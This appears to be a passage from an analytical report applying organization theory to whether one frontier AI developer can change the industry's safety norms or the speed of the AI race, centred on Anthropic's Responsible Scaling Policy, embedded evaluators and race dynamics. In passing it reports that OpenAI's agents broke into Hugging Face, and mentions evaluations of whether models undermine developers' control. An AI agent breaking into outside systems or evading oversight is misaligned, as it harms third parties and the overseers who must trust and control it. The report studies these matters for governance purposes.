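AI has similar outsiders. An agreement among the leading American companies to slow down would not bind Chinese developers, who are not far behind. Three of the five companies with the most computing power (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) are better known for renting it out than for training frontier models. These three would lose business in a slowdown, so an agreement among model developers alone might not hold for long.

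### Which factors belong to which type

Frontier developers seem to face more than one type of environment at once, as Emery and Trist expected of most organizations. The race gets its speed mostly from rivalry, while many of its consequences spread through the wider field.

| Factor | Would it stop if frontier developers came to terms? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates and rankings | Yes, among those who agreed | Disturbed-reactive |
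| Spending on chips and data centers | Mostly, if the big cloud companies joined in | Disturbed-reactive |
| AI's part in AI research | Yes for now, perhaps not later | Between the two |
| Reactions to an accident at one developer | No, though shared precautions could make accidents rarer | Turbulent |
| Security weaknesses that new models expose everywhere | No, once the models are in use | Turbulent |
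| Public hostility to data centers, and lawsuits | Only in part, and slowly | Turbulent |

The entry for AI research could change soonest. A few companies still control the most capable models, and each can decide how far to let them work on their successors. If models that anyone can download become good enough at AI research, groups outside any agreement could continue it without the leading companies. These groups would still need a lot of computing power, and as long as that stays concentrated, its owners could limit how fast everyone else progresses.

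## What would count as shaping the environment, and theories that disagree

A company that owned most of the world's computing power could slow everyone's progress, and few people would deny that it had shaped its environment. Most claims that a developer has shaped its environment are less clear, partly because people use "shaping" to mean at least four different things.

A company adapts when it changes itself to suit new circumstances. After American export rules stopped DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best chips, for example, its engineers found ways to get more work out of weaker ones. This made DeepSeek less dependent on the best chips, but it gave the company no influence over the rules.

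A company influences a party it deals with when that party decides differently because of the company. For example, Anthropic would influence Amazon by persuading it to guard its data centers better.

A company changes the rules when its conduct alters what all its competitors have to do. For example, a developer could persuade Congress to require outside tests of every frontier model. That would require influencing legislators, so changing the rules differs from influencing a single party mainly in how many companies the result binds.

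Finally, a company can start a change that it cannot control. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it started a rush of investment that soon funded its competitors too.

A company can move a factor into its transactional environment only by influencing a party or changing the rules. Adaptation leaves the factor where it was, and setting off a change without steering it gives the company no control. One act can do several of these things at once. Anthropic's six-week delay was an adaptation to a danger in its own models, and Amodei also used it to argue for rules that would bind everyone.

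When Fred Emery compared changing one's circumstances to lighting a fire, he was illustrating directive correlation, a concept he took from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. The actor first changes the environment so that its later responses will work. Suppose a developer publishes a free test for dangerous behavior in AI models. A year later, large customers ask every supplier for results on the test, and the developer has meanwhile trained a model that does well on it. The developer has helped to create conditions in which its caution is an advantage.

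Emery saw a complication because the environment contains people who can do the same thing. For instance, a rival might train a model just to pass the test. Writing about social scientists, Emery thought that anyone who tried to steer people by cunning would almost certainly be outwitted in the end, so social scientists could succeed only by pursuing goals that the people they studied shared. The same may be true of a developer that wants its competitors to be more careful.

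### Telling influence from a common cause

Whether the company's conduct changed a decision is much harder to answer than the other two questions about influence, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Laws, contracts and company documents usually show who decides. Whether a change lasts becomes clear with time, as long as a real test comes along, such as a rival's release of a much better model.

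Rivals often act alike because they have faced the same event. Suppose a serious accident happens in the industry in half of all years. Each of two developers has an 80 percent chance of tightening its safety practices in a year with an accident and a 10 percent chance in a year without one. Neither responds to the other. Over many years, each developer will tighten its practices in about 72 percent of the years when the other does and about 23 percent of the years when the other doesn't.

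An observer who didn't know about the accidents would think that one company was following the other. The pattern disappears if the observer looks only at years with an accident, when each company has an 80 percent chance of tightening whatever the other does. If E is the event and A and B are the two companies' decisions to tighten, a common cause alone gives P(B | A, E) = P(B | not A, E). If A encourages B, P(B | A, E) is larger.

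OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's in November are a real example of the problem. Anthropic may have found it easier to stop because OpenAI already had, or both may have been reacting to signs that their models were getting harder to control.

Timing can help separate influence from a common cause. A company can't have copied a decision that it didn't know about or expect, so if both companies decided in the same week, a common cause is more likely. However, a gap of three months doesn't prove influence, because one company may be slower to react to the same cause. Close rivals also try to anticipate each other, so a company may act first because it expects the other to act.

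The reasons companies give are useful evidence, but they aren't always the real ones. A chief executive may not want to admit to following a competitor, or may praise a competitor's example to pressure a third company. Internal documents written before the decision are better evidence than an announcement made after it. The details of what a company adopts can also be revealing, because an accident can explain why two developers start testing for the same danger but not why both choose the same unusual threshold.

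The most useful comparison is with firms that faced the same event but not the developer's influence. If six of the eight companies that share a large customer with Anthropic adopt one of its practices, and five of eight similar companies without such a customer do too, the customer probably made little difference. Such comparisons are difficult in frontier AI because there are few developers and they all read the same news. It may be easier to study one channel of influence, such as a contract that binds some suppliers but not others.

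Like outside observers, companies have difficulty judging how much they have influenced the industry. Levitt and March (1988) noted that organizations find it harder to learn from experience when other organizations are adapting at the same time. A developer may believe that its example changed the industry when its competitors were already changing for their own reasons.

### Room to choose, and power over others

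Evidence about one decision doesn't show how often influence of this kind is possible. Organization theorists have disagreed about that since the 1970s. In *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) sorted the main schools by whether they study single organizations or whole populations, and by whether they attribute outcomes to circumstances or to people's choices. They placed Emery and Trist among the theorists of collective action, who expect organizations to manage their surroundings by negotiating with one another.

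Astley and Van de Ven thought opposed theories could describe different sides of the same thing, so they didn't declare any school correct. But a developer considering stricter safety practices wants to know what will happen if it adopts them, and the theories predict different outcomes.

John Child, a British management researcher, argued in 1972 against the view that an organization's size, technology and surroundings determine its structure. In his account, which he called strategic choice, the people who hold power in an organization choose its structure, try to manipulate features of its environment, and decide what level of performance is good enough. These decisions are partly political. Astley and Van de Ven explain that the choice of a performance standard matters because managers who accept a lower economic return have room to pursue other aims.

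Child's theory implies that a developer can tighten its practices alone for as long as its leaders accept the consequences, such as ranking third instead of first. It gives no reason to expect competitors to follow, since their leaders make their own choices. A developer's leaders may also have less choice if other people gain power over the company. Anthropic's new shareholders, for instance, may be less willing than its founders to accept third place.

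*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) gives a more specific account of how one organization gains influence over another. In this account, organizations need resources that others control, so they try to manage the people and organizations they depend on. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the idea of power behind this to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere. Two organizations can have power over each other, as when General Motors needed Fisher Body for car bodies and Fisher Body needed General Motors as its main buyer.

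Davis and Cobb summarize the theory's practical advice as choosing the least constraining way to reduce dependence. A company can look for other suppliers, or grow so large that others have to consider its wishes. If that isn't enough, it can join an association, form an alliance, offer a board seat to someone it depends on, or buy the company it depends on, which is the most constraining option. It can also turn to the government. For example, a large Michigan real estate firm facing an unwanted takeover bid persuaded the state legislature to pass a law preventing the takeover.

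*External Control of Organizations* has separate chapters on the "negotiated environment" of joint ventures, shared directors, associations and cartels, and the "created environment" of law and social sanction. The negotiated environment corresponds roughly to influencing a party, and the created environment to changing the rules.

The theory predicts that a developer's stricter practices will spread to those who need something from it and can't easily get it elsewhere. A security firm that earns most of its income from Anthropic would probably meet Anthropic's new standards. OpenAI needs nothing from Anthropic, so it has no such reason to follow them. Anthropic could influence OpenAI only through an organization that OpenAI does need, such as a large customer, a cloud company or a government. Google is a harder case, because Anthropic depends on it for computing power while competing with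 its models.

*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) found that the theory had done well in several areas of research, but that scholars had neglected its most distinctive insight: an organization's environment consists of other organizations with different aims. Those differing aims are a serious obstacle for a developer trying to work through other organizations. A cloud company may support stricter security but oppose anything that reduces demand for computing, and a government may want safer models without wanting to fall behind China.

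The original evidence is weaker than the theory's reputation might suggest. Pfeffer and Salancik found, for example, that joint ventures were most common in moderately concentrated industries, which fits their idea that companies form ties where they can manage their dependence. But Davis and Cobb point out that much of Pfeffer and Salancik's data described whole industries rather than individual companies, and a pattern among groups need not hold for their members. For instance, American states with more immigrants once had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than other citizens.

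The problem was severe for shared directors. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that such ties between competitors varied with how concentrated an industry was, although American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The data put companies as different as DuPont, Merck and Avon in a single chemical industry, so a director shared by a drug company and a perfume maker would have looked like a tie between rivals. Even perfect data on mergers and board seats would show only that companies try to manage their surroundings, not whether they succeed.

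### Selection and imitation

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed that industries change mainly because some organizations fail and others replace them. They doubted that existing organizations could adapt enough. *Organizational Ecology*, a later summary of the theory, lists obstacles to adaptation such as money already invested in equipment, decision makers' limited information, and the balance of power inside the organization. An organization that no longer suits its niche, the set of resources that supports its type, therefore tends to disappear.

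Selection can change an industry even if no company in it changes its behavior. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one start at the same size. The careless one doubles every year because it releases products sooner, while the careful one grows by 50 percent a year. After four years, the careful developer's share of their combined business has fallen from 50 percent to 24 percent. If customers came to prefer careful suppliers, selection would favor the careful developer instead.

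Population ecology therefore predicts that a developer that tightens its practices alone will survive only if enough customers, investors or officials reward caution. Otherwise it will shrink and its practices will become rarer. In either case, the theory predicts that its competitors won't follow its example.

This theory fits frontier AI poorly. Astley and Van de Ven report that population ecologists themselves thought it worked much better for small, powerless organizations with scattered resources than for large, well-connected ones where resources are concentrated. Large corporations seldom fail, partly because they operate in many niches and can move money between them. Google could lose the AI race for years without going out of business. Selection might still act inside such a company if its managers moved chips and staff from a cautious project to a faster one.

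In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in an established field become so similar. They called this process isomorphism and described three kinds of pressure behind it. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organizations that others depend on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organizations to copy others that seem successful or legitimate. Normative pressure comes from professionals, who share training and standards and bring them from one employer to the next.

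Of these four theories, theirs gives a developer acting alone the best chance of being copied by rivals that don't depend on it. Nobody knows exactly how to make a powerful AI model safe, and the leading companies hire from the same small group of researchers. If the developer is admired, rivals may copy its practices before anyone has shown that they work. But they may copy only what is easy to see, such as a published policy, and leave their own decisions about training and release largely unchanged.

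Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that pressures toward similarity matter more than pressures toward difference. Their theory explains how practices spread when they do, but doesn't imply that they always will. The problem of common causes also arises again here, because a new law that pushes all developers the same way can leave the industry looking as uniform as imitation can, though in imitation one developer influences another. Schneiberg and Clemens complain that researchers in this tradition have put more effort into showing that organizations and their wider institutions are associated than into identifying the mechanism that links them.

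These findings would count against the predictions for a developer that acts alone:

| Theory | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Strategic choice | Leaders in firm control, who were willing to accept the cost, still could not keep the stricter practices |
| Resource dependence | Rivals copied the developer although they needed nothing from it and nobody they depended on wanted them to |
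| Population ecology | Established rivals thoroughly changed their practices in response, and no company failed or shrank |
| Isomorphism | Rivals that admired the developer, and were unsure what to do themselves, ignored its practices |

### Merrelyn Emery on active adaptation

Merrelyn Emery tests theories of adaptation by asking "adaptation to what?" She argues that a theory can't explain adaptation unless it includes an environment linked by laws to the organizations in it. Child's theory would probably do badly on this test because it concentrates on the people who choose.

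Her own position in May 2026 only partly matches the division into transactional and contextual environments. She describes the exchanges between an organization and its environment (L12 and L21) as transactional and, like Fred Emery in his later work, treats L22 as one field that everyone shares. But she doesn't speak of a contextual environment or sort customers, suppliers and legislators into inner and outer groups. She treats dealings with legislators and customers as equally transactional, and holds that the field affects what is possible in both.

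She doesn't think the field is beyond human influence either, since she writes that system and environment "determine each other". In her history of the past 60 years, the youth movements of the 1960s and 1970s weakened people's respect for authority. Conservative governments and private companies then pushed back with free-market policies, which she blames for growing inequality. In these examples people changed the field, but no single company did so alone.

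She uses the phrase "active adaptive planning" without defining it. The active part seems to come from Fred Emery's use of directive correlation. Merrelyn Emery ties it to cooperation, organizations whose members have equal status, and the shared ideals of homonomy (roughly, a sense of belonging to something larger than oneself), nurturance, humanity and beauty.

The 1965 paper predicted that shared values would hold a turbulent field together. She says she learned otherwise from her planning workshops, where people of different religions, or from ethnic groups in conflict, had no difficulty cooperating on purposes they cared about. In her account, they needed a shared set of ideals.

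This sets a demanding standard for an AI developer. She considers it maladaptive to improve a hierarchical organization without replacing the hierarchy. A company that tightened its safety practices on its chief executive's orders would therefore not meet her conditions, even if its models became safer. She doesn't discuss AI safety, and mentions language models mainly as a source of technological uncertainty.

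Her evidence comes largely from workshops run by people who already believed in the method. It shows that people who disagree can plan together, which is encouraging, but the participants were not competing for the same chips, customers and investors. It also doesn't show that equal status is necessary. It would be good evidence against that claim if even one conventional, hierarchical company had changed its industry's rules for the better and kept them changed when this became expensive.

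## Whether one developer can change the industry's safety norms

Anthropic's founders believed that one careful company could make the others more careful, a process its chief executive calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways for this to happen:

- Anthropic publishes a technical method for making models safer, and other companies adopt it.
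- Its practices attract talented people, and other companies match the practices.
- It publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the industry.

Amodei claims that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### What recruits can and cannot enforce

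When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This fits resource dependence theory better than direct imitation would. OpenAI depends on researchers, and a researcher who turns down a job there over a safety practice gives it a reason to change. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check what the other companies did about it.

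The message may also mislead the companies that receive it. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

Cost probably limits which safety practices recruits can get a developer to adopt. If a developer loses ten researchers a year because it lacks some practice, and it values each at $5 million, it has reason to spend up to $50 million a year on that practice. Publishing a safety policy costs far less than that, but holding back a leading model for two months would probably cost far more.

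### Publishing methods and risks

Anthropic's best example of a copied method is the set of classifiers it built to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have learned from Anthropic, but such screening is a fairly obvious precaution, and any developer has reason to fear being the one whose model helped a terrorist.

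Publishing analyses of risk is harder, because the evidence can contain trade secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

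### The cost of being ahead

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

Whether Anthropic's presence at the front is worthwhile depends on how much sooner it brings dangerously capable models and how much the practices it spreads cut the risk from them. Both are hard to estimate. Suppose each extra year of safety research before those models arrive would cut the risk by a tenth. If Anthropic's presence brings them a year closer, the practices it spreads have to cut the risk by a tenth just to make up for the lost year.

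Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's influence on safety norms outweighs the effect of speeding up AI development. He thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as toward better safety, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, taking the lead gains Anthropic only some extra influence, and only that extra influence should be weighed against the acceleration.

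Anthropic's commercial interests raise another doubt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A leading company's proposals may still be good, but it has an incentive to favor norms that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

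### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The longest-running test of the race to the top began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough, for example, to help people make biological weapons. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined because it couldn't yet tell what more capable models would require.

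In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic also promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, and to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

The promise had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise therefore already depended on competitors, although many people outside the company thought it was binding.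 Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### How the frameworks spread

By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months after Anthropic announced its own. Legislators then drew on the same principles. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for published frameworks on catastrophic risk.

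OpenAI's framework is the most likely case of direct influence. It appeared in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's and before any government required one, and it also tied safeguards to levels of capability. A shared worry about dangerous models could explain why both companies wrote safety policies that autumn, but it doesn't explain as well why the policies had such a similar design.

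Governments, rather than Anthropic, may well have led most of the other companies to publish their frameworks. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised in front of governments to publish frameworks of this kind. Those that did so afterwards were keeping that promise, whatever they thought of Anthropic. But the officials who sought the promise already had Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents as examples. Anthropic may have influenced the later companies mainly by giving governments something practical to ask for.

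The laws have also made the norm harder to abandon. A company that once published a framework to impress recruits is now legally required to publish one in some places. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks, which probably helped the laws pass because these companies had little reason to oppose them.

Publishing a framework is the least demanding part of the original policy, however, and the easiest for others to see. DiMaggio and Powell's theory of imitation would predict that this part in particular spreads. The theory leaves open whether companies will give up anything important when their own framework requires it.

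### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omitted the promise. It argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

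In Emery and Trist's terms, Anthropic had decided that the total risk from AI belonged to its contextual environment and that it could not reduce that risk by its own direct actions.

The company also reviewed what the policy had achieved since 2023. It counted these as successes:

- The policy had pushed its own staff to develop stronger safeguards, including the classifiers.
- It had managed to put the ASL-3 safeguards into practice in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.
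- Other companies and governments had taken up the idea of a framework.

Anthropic had hoped that the thresholds would create agreement about the dangers, because a model crossing one would give it strong evidence to show to governments and competitors. This mostly failed. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

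Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it might one day need were out of reach for any single company. The research organization RAND had described a security level, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, but considered it "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

### Separate lists for the company and the industry

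In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could do the work of large research teams. The company set the threshold for such AI at a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at roughly RAND's SL4, one level below the highest, SL5. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, complete records of its critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and regular Risk Reports. These promises are mostly about effort and openness, and the company says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

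Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but later saw it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and by its own argument lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the added risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They also credited the company with keeping all its existing safeguards and publishing more about models it uses only internally.

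They objected that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that it would largely grade its own work, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argued that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay, which outlines a federal law, partly addresses that point.

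Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is in tension with its case for a race to the top. Anthropic argues that rivals follow its example, but also that they would carry on if it stopped. These claims can both be true if rivals copy easy practices and ignore burdensome ones. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act. Anthropic gave up the promise before testing whether a pause would have that effect.

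### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
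| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

No row of the table contains a commitment to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The promise to match careful competitors also requires evidence about every one of them. If there were four, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, there would be about a 41 percent chance that all four did.

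Conditional promises can protect a good norm but may not be able to start one. Suppose three developers each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other two have them. If all three already have strong safeguards, none has a reason to drop them, but if all three have weak ones, each can wait forever without breaking its promise. To change that, one developer has to accept the disadvantage of adopting strong safeguards first, or a government has to make all three adopt them together.

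Anthropic revised the policy four more times in 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It still listed the July revision, version 3.4, as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the appendix on competitors.

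No version of the policy since February has required Anthropic to pause, but in November it delayed its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also held back the general release of new advanced models.

### Keeping to a published framework

A norm of publishing frameworks does little for safety if companies don't follow them. Anthropic checked its own record after the first year, and Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

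- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they may have made the model look weaker than it was.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to show that a model was still a safe distance from a dangerous level, as the policy required.

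The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. That seems fair for a three-day delay, but the judgment is harder to assess for tests that may have understated a model's abilities. The company then extended the deadline from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It announced both changes, and either may have been sensible. But a company will rarely breach its standard if it can rewrite the standard just before having to meet it.

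Thresholds also leave room for judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for both automated research and biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

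Anthropic has done better on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By April it had met two of the goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a third in October, almost three months before the target date, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic tested the system against the combined findings of outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses, which is a demanding comparison, but it judged the result itself.

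OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to safety work. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, claimed that the company hadn't kept the pledge. The Decoder reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed the pledge. Outsiders can hardly settle such a dispute without seeing how the company uses its computing power.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei made the commitment without waiting for competitors and asked governments to require the same of them.

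OpenAI had already described using third parties to test its models and safeguards, but outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them.

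Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR had six people at Anthropic and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It also mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into.

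OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks across the company's models and safety practices | Employee-like, for a team of six |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Limited to an agreed scope, for a team of six over four months |
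| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On site for six weeks |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | Records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff |

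Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which OpenAI's six-week pilot can't provide.

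The assessors won some useful rights. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Anthropic's evaluators face redactions too, as METR found, so the main difference between the companies is how widely evaluators may look and for how long.

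### Who or what persuaded OpenAI

Anthropic's example probably explains the timing and wording of Altman's pledge. He made it in response to Amodei's essay, within days, and offered the same kind of access. A common cause alone is unlikely to have produced such a close match.

But the Hugging Face incident was also an obvious common cause. It had happened at OpenAI, which therefore had more reason than anyone to show that outsiders could examine its models. Amodei cited it as one of his reasons for acting, so without it he might have made no commitment for Altman to answer.

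Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised, under an accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said that it was fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects OpenAI of retreating to the accord, the weaker of its two promises. If he is right, Anthropic's example led its main rival to make a pledge but not to keep it in full.

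Other developers' behavior could help separate these explanations. If the accord is the main cause, its signatories will probably bring in evaluators on roughly the accord's terms, whether or not they compete with Anthropic for staff. If Anthropic's example matters more, the companies that lose recruits to it will probably go further than the accord requires. OpenAI will have to decide whether to renew Apollo's pilot after four months, when it will know what the evaluators found and how burdensome it was to host them.

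## Whether one developer can change the speed of the race

At least twice, one developer has made its rivals hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because it feared embarrassing mistakes. Within weeks its managers declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products, and in February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI and built its technology into the Bing search engine. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its own chatbot in March.

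Anthropic's restraint that year had no comparable effect. The company had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released a chatbot anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, because investors feared AI would need fewer chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the new competitor invigorating and promised to bring some releases forward. Alibaba released a new model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday.

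R1's influence on release timing is less certain than ChatGPT's. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that it was about two weeks away. R1 may have had more effect on price, since o3-mini was the first reasoning model OpenAI let people use for free.

OpenAI did not want Google to hurry, and DeepSeek gained nothing when Alibaba rushed. Each company started a change it couldn't control, so neither brought the speed of the race into its transactional environment.

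### Why speeding up needs no consent

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached. One developer can raise it alone, but holding it still requires every developer close to the top to stop. Race dynamics add to this imbalance, because developers gain by hurrying and lose by waiting.

Honest disagreement about danger also makes it more likely that some developer will take a risky step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome even if everyone means well. Suppose six developers consider a step that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

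Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of work. They argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and adds to risks the racer shares, so it may not be in anyone's interest. If they are right, a developer might slow down without any agreement, but the race as a whole wouldn't slow much unless the developer's rivals saw their interests the same way.

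### A leader that stops for six months

Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The result depends almost entirely on the rivals:

| What the rivals do | How long the frontier stands still | Where the leader is when it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their speed | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| Lose a quarter of their speed until they catch up | 2.67 months | 3.33 months behind |
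| Stop for the same six months | 6 months | 2 months ahead |

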